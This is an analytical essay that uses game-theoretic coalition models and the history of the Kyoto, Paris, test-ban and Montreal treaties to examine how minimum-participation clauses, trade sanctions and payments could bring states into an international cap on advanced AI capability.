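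The size of a stable group depends heavily on the assumed cost and benefit curves. The FAO report tries four combinations. One gives a stable group of three countries, one gives a group of two, and one gives no group. The fourth can give anything from zero to every country, depending on the values chosen.

Karp and Simon explain much of this variation. They consider actors that can choose how much to hold back, and that would each hold back a little even alone. If benefits are proportional to total restraint, and the cost of each further step rises at a steady or accelerating rate, at most three actors will join. Nearly all earlier papers assumed costs of this kind, although standard economic theory doesn't require it. If the cost of each further step rises more slowly at high levels of restraint, the stable group can be any size, including everyone.

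They also show, using an example of countries that generate power from coal, gas or solar panels, how an intermediate option can enlarge the group. The same can happen in the ten-actor example if each actor can also take a half-measure that costs it 1.2 and gives everyone 1.1. Seven members that hold back fully now form a stable group, and each gains 14 − 7 = 7. If one left, the other six would switch to the half-measure, because they would get 5.4 each instead of the 5 they would get by continuing to hold back fully. The leaver would then get 6.6, less than the 7 it had as a member. The total gain for all ten actors rises from 52 to 91.

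This outcome is fragile. A pair that takes only the half-measure is also stable, and if the actors settle there, the total is just 19.6. If the cost of full restraint rises from 7 to 7.45, the group of seven breaks up and only the pair remains. Karp and Simon stress how sensitive large groups can be to such values. For AI, the half-measure also has to make people safer, which is doubtful if the danger begins abruptly at the ceiling.

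Differences between actors can help too. Finus and McGinty (2019), in *The anti-paradox of cooperation*, find that unequal countries can all join a group without payments between them, and with very large gains, if those that benefit most have the lowest costs. With payments, many other distributions of benefits and costs also work, and very uneven ones do especially well. Economists had long believed, without proof, that unequal countries would form smaller groups than equal ones unless some paid others to join.

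Another reply, *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018), gives repeated play a larger role. In its model, countries can abandon any agreement and negotiate a new one without knowing who will end up inside it. In the ten-actor example, each member of a group of four gets 1. If a new round produced another group of four, with places assigned at random, each actor would get 5.2 on average, so the members soon reopen talks. In a group of seven, each member gets 7 and prefers to stay if it expects a new round to produce only a group of four. If it were sure that a new round would produce another group of seven, it would abandon the agreement, because its average payoff would be 9.1.

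Large agreements therefore last only if their members think a new round of talks would be unlikely to succeed. At a discount factor of 0.9, the seven-member group can form and survive only if a new round has less than about a 4.5% chance of success. Karp and Sakamoto conclude that cooperation is not necessarily lowest where it is most valuable.

Harstad's notes describe a different threat that can hold a large group together. If one country stays out, the rest sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. Members then invest less in clean technology, because a country with more of it will have to cut emissions further under the next agreement. The lower investment also hurts the absent country, which makes staying out less attractive. The threat works only if the treaty leaves investment unregulated, and few countries join a treaty that covers investment too.

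These replies show that the group need not be small. But each result depends on particular costs, beliefs or treaty terms, and negotiators could not assume that a cap on AI would meet those conditions.

### Applying the model to AI

The ten actors in the example contribute equally, but in reality a few companies hold most of the world's advanced AI chips. Suppose each actor still loses 7 by holding back, but two leaders each provide a benefit of 6 to everyone and eight followers each provide 1. If all ten hold back, the total gain is still 130. The two leaders can now form a stable group without the followers. Each leader gets 12 − 7 = 5, and if one left, the other would get 6 − 7 = −1 by continuing to hold back, so it would stop too. A follower gets 12 by staying out, but only 12 + 1 − 7 = 6 by joining.

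Concentration therefore cuts the group from four members to two and raises the total gain from 52 to 106. This advantage shrinks as followers catch up, because more of the possible benefit then depends on their restraint, and the situation moves back towards the equal case.

The standard model also assumes that everyone agrees restraint is beneficial. Holdouts that reject the cap's aim disagree, and will not join. In the original example, the group needs only four members, so six actors can refuse without shrinking it. If a seventh refuses, the three willing actors left would lose by holding back, so the group falls from four members to none.

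Milder doubts make the group larger but less valuable. If all ten thought the benefit was 0.8 instead of 2, restraint would be worthwhile only with at least nine members, and they would estimate the total gain from full membership at 10 instead of 130.

The possibility that an outsider overtakes the members has the largest effect on the size of the group. Under a pollution treaty, a country that keeps polluting reduces the benefit of everyone else's cuts but seldom cancels it. If one AI developer passes the ceiling and causes a catastrophe, the members bear the losses from their restraint and get no benefit. Suppose each outsider in the ten-actor example has some independent chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that a single one wipes out the benefit for all ten actors.

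| Chance that each outsider overtakes | Size of stable group | Expected gain per member | Refusals that still leave a worthwhile group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 20% | 7 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 40% | 10 | 13 | 1 |

The danger makes the stable group larger because it makes free riding less rewarding. At 40%, the last outsider can expect 13 if it joins but only 10.8 if it stays out, because its own work may destroy the safety it enjoys. All ten therefore want to be members. But the cap also becomes much more fragile, since two firm refusals would end it, whereas the ordinary treaty could survive six. As the chance approaches 100%, the game becomes the all-or-none case, in which one refusal ends the cap.

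The threat of being overtaken raises the number of members the cap needs. Disagreement about the risk makes that number harder to reach, because sceptics are less willing to join.

Punishment is also harder. Countries that resume polluting for a year to punish a cheat can then stop, but developers that respond to a breach by building above the ceiling may create the very system the cap was meant to prevent. In Barrett's repeated game, the punishers keep the 2 that comes from the cheat's restraint. If their own building destroys that benefit, they get nothing. A group of four would then rather forgive, which brings 1 each, and a group of three has nothing to gain from restraint. The threat to resume building would therefore not hold any group together, whatever its size. Members would need a penalty that hurts the violator while they themselves stay below the ceiling, such as cutting off its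 trade or chip supply.

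## What does a minimum-participation clause achieve?

A minimum-participation clause delays a treaty's obligations until a stated number or share of actors has joined. Almost all international environmental treaties have one. For a cap on AI, it would protect early signatories from having to hold back alone. It could also deter free riders, because their refusal could keep the cap from taking effect and leave everyone free to build. But this deterrent works only if the willing actors would keep building when too few have joined, and they would often do better to adopt the cap anyway.

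### How the clause changes the choice to join

In the ten-actor example, an actor that holds back gives up 7 and provides a benefit of 2 to each of the ten, itself included. Without a clause, only four actors join. Now suppose a clause delays the treaty until all ten have signed. Once nine have signed, the tenth actor gets 20 − 7 = 13 if it signs. If it refuses, nobody holds back and it gets 0. It can no longer benefit from the others' restraint without contributing, so it signs.

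The clause also makes signing safe for an actor that doubts the others will sign, because if somebody else refuses, the treaty never takes effect and the signatory has given up nothing. This matters most when one breach would ruin the cap for everyone, since each actor would otherwise need to be very sure of every rival before capping its own AI. The clause doesn't remove the risk that others sign and later break their promise.

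Lower thresholds work the same way. If the treaty needs eight members and exactly eight have signed, none wants to leave, because leaving would cancel the treaty. The last column of the table shows what happens if one of the needed members refuses and the others waive the rule.

| Members required | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain | Gain per member if one refuses and the rest go ahead |
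|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 52 | −1 |
| 6 | 5 | 12 | 78 | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 16 | 104 | 7 |
| 10 | 13 | none | 130 | 11 |

Under the all-ten rule, if one actor refuses to join, the other nine get nothing by keeping to the clause and 11 each by ignoring it. If they ignore it, the refuser gets 18, more than the 13 it would get as a member, so an actor that expects this will refuse. A second actor can then reason the same way about the remaining nine, and the group shrinks until it reaches four. It stops there because three members would be worse off going ahead than giving up. A group of four forms without any clause, so the clause enlarges the group only if something stops the members from waiving it.

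The nine might wait if they think the refuser will give in. They can go ahead now and get 11 in every period, or wait one period in the hope of getting 13 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is better only if they see at least a 61% chance that the refuser will join. The refuser gains by holding out for a period if it sees more than a 29% chance that the nine will go ahead without it. Each side can easily believe that the other will yield first.

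Waiting does more harm to an AI cap than to most treaties, because developers keep building in the meantime. If each period of waiting carried a 10% chance that somebody would cross the ceiling and permanently destroy the benefit, and nine of ten actors could avoid that risk by going ahead without the tenth, they would do so even if they were certain the tenth would join next period.

The calculation changes if the refuser is likely to cross the ceiling. With nine members and one outsider that has a chance p of ruining the cap, each member can expect a net benefit of 18(1 − p) − 7. This is negative once p exceeds about 61%, so the nine would then abandon the cap. The clause's threat is most believable in this case, but it would not change the outsider's decision. If the outsider wants the cap to succeed, it would join even without the clause, because at that level of danger it would no longer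 gain from free riding, and if it rejects the cap's aim, it would not mind seeing the cap collapse.

### Choosing the threshold

*Creating a good atmosphere* (Black, Levi and de Meza, 1993) models such a rule for a greenhouse-gas treaty in which governments are unsure how much others value the treaty. A government then can't tell whether its own signature will decide the outcome. The next table gives a rough idea of this difficulty using the ten-actor example. It assumes that each of the other nine signs with a probability of 80%, independently of the rest, and that nobody waives the rule.

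| Members required | Chance that the treaty starts if the tenth actor signs | Tenth actor's expected gain from signing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 91% | −2.5 |
| 8 | 74% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 44% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 13% | 1.7 |

If the treaty needs seven signatures to take effect, it will probably start without the tenth actor, so that actor prefers to stay out. If it needs ten, the tenth actor's signature is essential, but signing would probably achieve nothing because another actor is likely to refuse. The incentive to sign is strongest at a threshold of nine, although the treaty would still fail more often than not. A negotiator who wants the cap to start soon might prefer eight, where the incentive is only just positive.

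Governments also have to agree on the threshold. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models this as a unanimous vote held before countries decide whether to join. Countries can agree on a demanding threshold even if some intend to stay out, because outsiders also benefit from a large membership. In the ten-actor example, an outsider gets 16 when eight others hold back and 8 when four do. A state's support for a strict clause is therefore weak evidence that it intends to sign.

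*Minimum participation rules with heterogeneous countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2009) extended this analysis to unequal countries. When countries are unequal, it matters whether the threshold counts members or the benefits they provide. Take the earlier case in which two leaders each provide a benefit of 6 to everyone and eight followers each provide 1. If the rule requires five members, the treaty could start with five followers, each of which would get 5 − 7 = −2. If the rule requires members to supply 75% of the possible benefit, the treaty needs both leaders and at least three followers, and each of those five would get 15 − 7 = 8.

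Even under this rule, a follower may refuse to join. If one of the three did, the two leaders and the other two followers would still gain 7 each by going ahead, and the refuser would get 14. Concentration makes the threat to wait less believable, because the leaders gain from a cap between the two of them whatever the followers do.

### Do people join in experiments?

In one laboratory version of the game, players voted on how many members an agreement would need, without knowing when their turn to join would come. They then decided in turn whether to join, seeing what earlier players had done. The minimum-participation rule worked very well when the best outcome required everyone to join. When it required only some players to join, they often blocked agreements that would have left every member better off, apparently because those who stayed out would have gained more.

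A dislike of unequal gains can explain this. Suppose an actor's satisfaction falls by half the average lead the other nine have over it. A place in the group of four, where six outsiders are each 7 ahead, is worth 1 − 2.3 = −1.3, so the actor refuses. It would still accept a place in a group of five, which is worth about 1.1. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition, and cooperation*, estimated that at least 40% of people dislike being behind more strongly than this.

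Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) found a similar reluctance in *Institution formation in public goods games*. Players in groups of four chose whether to join an institution that would make its members contribute, and the joiners then voted on whether to set it up. They mostly set it up when all four had joined, and often refused when someone had stayed out. *Not it* (2010), on voluntary coalitions, adds that people hurry to opt out when free riding pays more, which leaves the slower players to decide whether to contribute.

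These results suggest that willing actors might let a cap fail rather than waive the rule for a free rider, even if that left them worse off. That would make the clause more credible than the payoffs imply. But it would make a partial cap harder to start, even if the states left out had no prospect of reaching the ceiling. However, students playing for small sums may tolerate a failed agreement more easily than a government that expects a catastrophe.

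### Kyoto, Paris and the test ban

Three treaties show that the effect of a minimum-participation clause depends heavily on what it counts. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances also had such a clause, but it restricted trade with non-members too, so the clause's record has to be judged together with those restrictions.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
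| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force after just over seven years |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 parties with 55% of global greenhouse-gas emissions | In force after less than eleven months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by 44 named states | Still not in force after thirty years |

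Under a share threshold, an actor is indispensable if the others together fall short of the threshold. Kyoto's was 55% of the relevant emissions, so while every country might still join, only one with more than 45% would have been indispensable. No country was that large, but the United States, which had 36.1%, refused to ratify in 2001. That left 63.9%. Russia had 17.4%, and without it the remaining countries had only 46.5%, so the US refusal let Russia decide alone whether the treaty took effect.

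Russia used that position. In 2001 it secured nearly double its original allowance for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified Kyoto that November, and the protocol came into force in February 2005. The clause helped bring in Russia but not the United States, whose absence the other members had to accept.

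The Paris Agreement took effect quickly partly because no single country could block it. China and the United States accounted for about 20% and 18% of the emissions counted toward the 55% threshold, so the other countries could have reached it without them. Joining was also easy because each government chose its own target. The speed of ratification is therefore weak evidence of how governments would respond to a cap that required their leading companies to stop.

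A minimum-participation clause usually governs only the start of a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty does not end just because membership later falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless its text says otherwise. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force both times it left. In the ten-actor example, an actor could sign to start the treaty, wait out the notice period and leave, raising its payoff from 13 to 18. To prevent this, a cap would need a standing condition that ends members' obligations if membership falls too low. The remaining members would then again be tempted to carry on without the actor that left.

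### How a list of names gives each state a veto

The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, so any one of them can hold it up. The list covers states that took part in the final talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. Several nuclear powers insisted that it include India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected to being listed and blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly.

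Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but have not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. With such a long list, at least one state was likely to hold out. If each of the 44 states had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be about 10%. Even at 99% each, it would be 64%.

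The test ban also shows why the threat that a treaty won't take effect without the holdouts can be empty. Most states kept refraining from nuclear tests although the treaty never entered into force, and from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea announced any. A state that stayed out could therefore benefit from nearly every other state's restraint. The clause did disadvantage the treaty's supporters, because on-site inspections can begin only when the treaty is in force.

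The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set demanding conditions for entry into force but let each state waive them for itself, so willing states did not have to wait for the others. The treaty took effect in 1969 among the first states to waive the conditions. Brazil had ratified without a waiver, and the treaty did not take effect there until 1994. The waivers brought the treaty into force much sooner in the rest of the region, but they removed the clause's pressure on Brazil.

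An indispensable actor can demand payment for joining a treaty, even if it doesn't oppose it. If the nine willing actors would go ahead anyway, the tenth's signature is worth 2 to each of them, or 18 in total. The tenth needs at least 5 to give up free riding, so they could agree on a payment between 5 and 18. If the nine would really stay idle without the tenth, its signature is worth 13 to each, or 117 in total. A stricter clause deters free riding but increases what a single actor can demand. Under an all-ten rule, every actor has this power, and if all ten make large demands, there could be no deal that everyone accepts.

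### Which actors would an AI cap make indispensable?

A cap could count states, chips, developers or chip production. Each choice gives power to different actors.

| What the threshold counts | Who becomes indispensable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| States | Usually nobody | States without advanced AI can start the treaty |
| Share of advanced chips | The largest host country, and others only at a high threshold | Shares change, and some owners are unknown |
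| Named developers | Their home governments | The list misses new developers |
| Control of chip production | Taiwan and a few other suppliers | Existing chips remain in use |

A threshold based only on the number of states that join makes a treaty easy to bring into force and hard to block. But Andorra and the United States count equally toward it, though only the United States has developers near the frontier. A high number of members may give the treaty legitimacy, but a leading developer can't tell from that number whether its closest rivals have stopped.

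A share of chips is a better measure of who could break the cap, but the 55% threshold used in Kyoto and Paris would be too low. Suppose the United States hosted 70% of the world's advanced chips and China 15%. The United States would then meet a 55% threshold alone, and the cap would bind it even if China stayed out. Only a threshold above 85% would require China to join. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, smaller companies and unknown owners hold about 17% of frontier chips, so governments might be unable to show that they had met a threshold much above 83%.

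The parties would also have to choose a date for measuring the shares. Kyoto used 1990 emissions, which made each country's weight predictable. Chip stocks grow so fast that shares measured on a fixed date would soon be a poor guide to who matters. If the treaty used current shares instead, a holdout could make itself indispensable by buying more chips while the talks continued.

A clause that named developers would cover the right companies on the day of signing. In practice, it would require their home governments to join, so a company that opposed the cap could try to block it everywhere by persuading a single legislature not to ratify. The list would also become outdated. One drawn up at the start of 2023 would have missed xAI and DeepSeek, both founded later that year.

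A threshold based on chip production would make Taiwan indispensable, and perhaps also the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. Neither has a leading AI developer to restrain, so joining might be a smaller sacrifice for them than for the United States or China. But they would give up some of their most valuable sales, and could ask for compensation or security guarantees in return.

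Taiwan's legal status complicates any such rule. Scher and colleagues point to its position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, but its participation clause would then have to count a declaration and acceptance of inspections in place of ratification.

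Negotiators could also require ratification by a few named states plus a minimum number of others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, plus forty other states, and it came into force in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. France and China stayed out until 1992 but had no power to stop it from taking effect. A similar AI clause might require ratification by the United States and China, plus states that together hold a set share of the remaining chips. Either country could still block the cap, but a cap that lacked either one would achieve little. It is harder to decide whether to name a third state, because doing so would ensure that the cap includes that state but would also give it a veto.

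### What the AI treaty drafts provide

Miotti's draft comes into force sixty days after any two states have ratified it. No particular state's ratification is therefore essential, and the clause puts no pressure on a third state to join. If two of the equal actors in the example ratified, each would get 4 − 7 = −3. The draft makes more sense if the two leaders ratify first, since together they gain even if no followers join, but the text doesn't require this. A member may leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

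*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI draft on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets no number of ratifications for entry into force. It does count several deadlines from that date, including 120 days to move large chip clusters into declared facilities. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats on a council of fifteen, so Britain, France and Russia would have a privileged place because of their standing in the UN, whatever their position in AI.

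Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without the United States and China. The closing articles of their draft cover revision and withdrawal but set no ratification threshold. The two countries are therefore politically indispensable, but no clause delays everyone's obligations until both have ratified. Such a clause would be simple to add and would protect other states from stopping while either country continued.

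Delaying entry into force would be harmful under this draft, which bans only new large training runs. A larger model trained before then may remain in use, and its developer may train it further within the lower limit for existing models. Developers therefore have a reason to finish their largest runs while governments wait for a reluctant state to join. A demanding participation threshold could raise the level of AI that exists when the cap begins, unless the leaders agree on an interim pause.

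A single member can also block decisions after the treaty takes effect. The council in Scher and colleagues' draft acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. That body's director can tighten a compute threshold in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If one member blocks a lower limit for a year, algorithmic progress at the threefold rate would make the permitted compute three times as effective.

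Reluctant powers may ask for a council seat as a condition of joining. Scher and colleagues expect states to negotiate over seats according to their bargaining strength, and each new seat would bring another veto. If each member independently had a 90% chance of approving a needed change, the chance that all of them would approve it would be 81% with two members and 59% with five. The If Anyone Builds It draft avoids this problem for compute thresholds by letting a majority of the council decide, but it gives every party a veto over amendments to the main text.

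The one binding AI treaty already open for signature, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three by Council of Europe members, according to Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark global AI treaty*. It contains no capability cap, but it shows how a low threshold can be met. Ratification by Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino, Uruguay and the European Union, which have all signed, would be enough. GPPi, a German policy institute, notes that China and other major AI actors are absent.

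Signatories have been slow to meet even this threshold. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, but the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories and only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. A low threshold prevents any one state from blocking a treaty, but it gives states little reason to ratify quickly.

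The MIRI drafts rely on other pressures to make states join and stay. Both require a withdrawing member to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. Members would not have to threaten to resume building themselves, as they must under a participation clause, where the need for that threat is a weakness. But they would still need a way to make the departing state comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite the sanctions that followed.

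## How did the Montreal Protocol win over holdouts, and would its methods work for AI?

The Montreal Protocol (1987) phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members pressured holdouts by restricting trade with them, which let them punish free riders without going back to using the chemicals. They also paid poorer countries to switch, and eventually every state joined. The same methods could probably draw in countries that want to buy or sell AI, but they would do much less to stop a government that expects a decisive advantage from exceeding the cap.

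### From 29 states to all of them

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam and to clean electronics, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. The original treaty required industrialised members to halve their production and consumption of CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and to freeze halons. Members later tightened this to a complete phase-out of halons by the end of 1993 and of CFCs by the end of 1995.

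The treaty could take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it. According to the list of early ratifications printed in the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), 29 states and the European Economic Community had ratified it by the end of 1988. Fourteen of these thirty parties did so in the last sixteen days of the year. Only six of the thirty were developing countries: Egypt, Kenya, Malta, Mexico, Nigeria and Uganda.

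The two-thirds rule put pressure on the largest consumers. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study by an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives 1986 figures for twenty leading consumers. The United States accounted for about 32% of their total and the European Community for 30%. Without the United States, nearly all the others would have had to ratify, because together they had about 68%. China had 4% and India 0.2%, so neither could block the treaty. But the rule gave them no reason to join, even though their consumption was about to grow quickly.

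The treaty needed other ways to bring in such countries.

| Measure | Start | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on importing CFCs and halons from non-members | January 1990 | Closed members' markets to outside producers |
| Ban on exporting them to non-members | January 1993 | Cut off outsiders that relied on imports |
| Exports to non-members no longer reduce counted consumption | January 1993 | Gave exporters a reason to recruit their customers |
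| Ban on importing listed products that contain them | By May 1993 | Shut out refrigerators, car air conditioners and similar goods |
| Ten-year delay for developing members | From the outset | Let them keep using cheap chemicals for longer |
| Multilateral Fund | Agreed in June 1990 | Paid developing members' extra costs |

The Montreal Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 counted as consuming 80. From 1993, if those 20 tonnes went to a non-member, the country counted as consuming all 100. At first, only developing members had to stop exporting to non-members. The amended text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), extends that ban to all members.

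A country could avoid the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions without joining if a meeting of the members found that it was keeping to the same limits and had reported its data. This aimed the penalty at countries that kept using the chemicals, whatever their formal status. A similar rule in an AI cap, worded to cover jurisdictions as well as states, could let Taiwan trade normally with members without settling whether it can sign a treaty.

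Developing countries qualified for the ten-year delay if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. India had about 800 million people in the late 1980s and China about 1.1 billion, so they could have used some 240,000 and 330,000 tonnes a year and still qualified. The United States used 364,000 tonnes in 1986. By 1994 China's use had nearly doubled and India's had almost tripled, though both started from a low base. Both countries therefore joined years before they restrained their use. An AI cap could not offer a similar delay to any country able to reach the capability ceiling before the delay ended.

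### Which inducements brought countries in?

South Korea offers the clearest evidence that the trade threat worked. Its CFC production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put its cost of switching away from CFCs well above what it could expect from the Fund. But it had exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty raised the prospect of a trade ban on goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined in 1992.

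Members never imposed that ban. In 1993 their technical panel advised against it because a circuit board cleaned with CFCs carries no detectable trace of them, and tests on other goods would have cost far more than they were worth. The possibility of losing the American and European markets had already helped change South Korea's decision.

China and India responded more to money. Both said they would join only with adequate financial help, and hard bargaining in London in June 1990 produced the Multilateral Fund. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, plus $80 million to cover China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Industrialised members agreed to contribute about $1.3 billion in total for 1991–99.

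Few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before the London meeting, but many did soon afterwards. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and the 24 countries still outside had a combined population of only about 120 million. In 2009 it became the first treaty of its kind that every UN member had ratified. These dates don't show how much of the growth was due to the Fund and how much to the trade bans, because the first import ban began only six months before the London meeting. The OECD also lists other motives for joining, including public concern about the ozone layer and signals from multinational companies that the chemicals were being phased out.

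*The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) attributes the high membership among developing countries mainly to the combination of the Fund and the threat of sanctions. Victor adds that it remained to be seen whether members would carry out the sanctions. The record is therefore better evidence for the effect of a threatened trade ban than of a prolonged one.

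### Why the trade threat was believable

Barrett argues that trade bans make each country want to join once enough others have. In the ten-actor example, an actor that holds back gives up 7 and provides a benefit of 2 to each of the ten, itself included. Suppose members also stop trading with outsiders, and every actor loses 1 for each actor it can't trade with.

| Others already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | What the bans cost each existing member if the actor stays out |
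|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

When nine others have joined, an outsider gains 18 from their restraint but loses 9 in trade, which leaves it with 9. It would get 13 by joining, so it joins. When only four have joined, the trade bans make joining slightly less attractive than it would be without them, because a new member has to stop trading with the five actors still outside. The tipping point is seven members.

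Payments can bring the group to that point. The fifth, sixth and seventh members would need payments of at least 6, 4 and 2 to make joining worthwhile, and the last actors would join without payment. This resembles the OECD's account of the ozone treaty, in which the Fund brought in China and India, and the trade bans then made membership the best choice for nearly everyone else.

The last column shows that such a threat is weak because members lose trade too. With nine members, each would gain 1 by lifting the ban on trade with the tenth country. They will keep the ban only if trading with the outsider would harm them by more than 1. Barrett's explanation for why it might is leakage, the shift of a restricted activity from members to outsiders. If CFC factories could move to a non-member and export back, members would lose business and the ozone layer would be no better off. If each member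 would lose 2 this way, a ban that prevented the loss would leave each better off by 1.

Leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty, makes free riding more harmful, but it also gives members a reason to carry out sanctions. The OECD found very few documented cases of factories moving to escape the treaty. Barrett adds that sanctions never have to be used if they are credible and large enough to deter everyone.

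### Was the ozone problem just easier?

The trade bans may get too much credit if countries had little reason to refuse the treaty. For the United States, the benefits of cutting CFCs exceeded the costs even if no other country made cuts. In *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (1988) estimated that the treaty's cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of $1,373 billion if it acted alone, or $3,575 billion if other countries took part. Most of the benefit came from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, so the totals depend heavily on how much weight the future gets. But the estimated benefit of acting alone was about sixty-five times the cost, whereas in the ten-actor example every actor loses by holding back alone.

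A few companies made most of the chemicals. DuPont, an American firm, produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In October 1986 it said that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. A producer that expected to lead in substitutes could gain from a worldwide ban on the old products, since the ban would also bind its competitors.

Substitutes also turned out to be cheaper than industry had predicted. American companies had argued that no affordable alternatives existed, but some firms saved money by switching. Texas Instruments saved over $300,000 a year in cleaning costs by redesigning its electronics production. In 1989 DuPont expected methods that used no fluorocarbons to replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it expected 49%. The treaty deserves some of the credit, because companies had little reason to invest in alternatives while CFCs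 remained legal and cheap.

These explanations account well for the first thirty ratifications, most of them by industrialised producers and consumers. They are less convincing for South Korea, which faced high switching costs, and for China and India, which refused to join without payment. Sanctions and payments might therefore extend an AI cap already agreed among the leading states, but the ozone treaty gives little reason to think they could create that agreement unless the leaders first had their own reasons to stop.

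### Late compliance, smuggling and secret production

Russia was the treaty's largest compliance problem. The evaluation office of the Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, estimates that Russia accounted for about 7% of world consumption and 10% of production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals in 1992. In 1995, Russia and four other former communist countries asked for five more years to phase them out. The treaty's compliance committee treated the request as an admission that they would miss the deadline and told Russia, Belarus and Ukraine to produce plans for catching up. The treaty's members found that Russia had complied in 1995 but expected it to be in breach in 1996, according to a decision published by the UN Environment Programme.

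According to UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*, Russia missed its agreed targets for 1999 and 2000 and stopped making CFCs only on 20 December 2000, almost five years after the original deadline. Barrett wrote in 1999 that other members had implicitly threatened Russia with trade restrictions and that the threat had worked, but the second claim now looks premature.

Money played a large part in closing Russia's CFC factories. Ten donor countries promised $19 million to compensate Russian producers, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility, according to *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*, from the environmental news site edie. Edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* says that the companies received the money only after inspectors confirmed that the plants were shut, and that the World Bank would monitor them for five more years. The price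 was low given that Russia had about half of the world's remaining capacity in 1998. An equivalent for AI would be to pay a developer after it dismantles a chip cluster and to keep checking the site.

The trade threat may also have weakened enforcement among members. According to Victor, many developing countries joined to avoid sanctions without knowing how they would meet their obligations, so they were wary of a strong compliance procedure. Even basic reporting was poor, and in 1995 about half the members had not yet supplied their data for 1993. Mauritania quickly reported its missing figures when members threatened it with the loss of the Fund's money, but that threat cannot work on a country that receives none.

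Smuggling grew as legal supply shrank, because owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners still wanted CFCs. The treaty still let developing countries make and buy the chemicals, and it exempted recycled stock from its limits, so smugglers could label new CFCs as recycled. The OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year and a remark that, for a time, only cocaine had a higher street value in Miami. In 1997 members agreed to require licences for imports and exports.

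The most serious known case of hidden production came after the worldwide phase-out in 2010. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that atmospheric CFC-11 had fallen only half as fast since 2012 as before. The paper calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although governments reported almost no production. Measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and other sites suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. Investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese foam manufacturers who said they were using CFC-11.

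*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down the source of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase explained at least 40–60% of the global rise. Too few stations covered the rest of the world to locate the remainder. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

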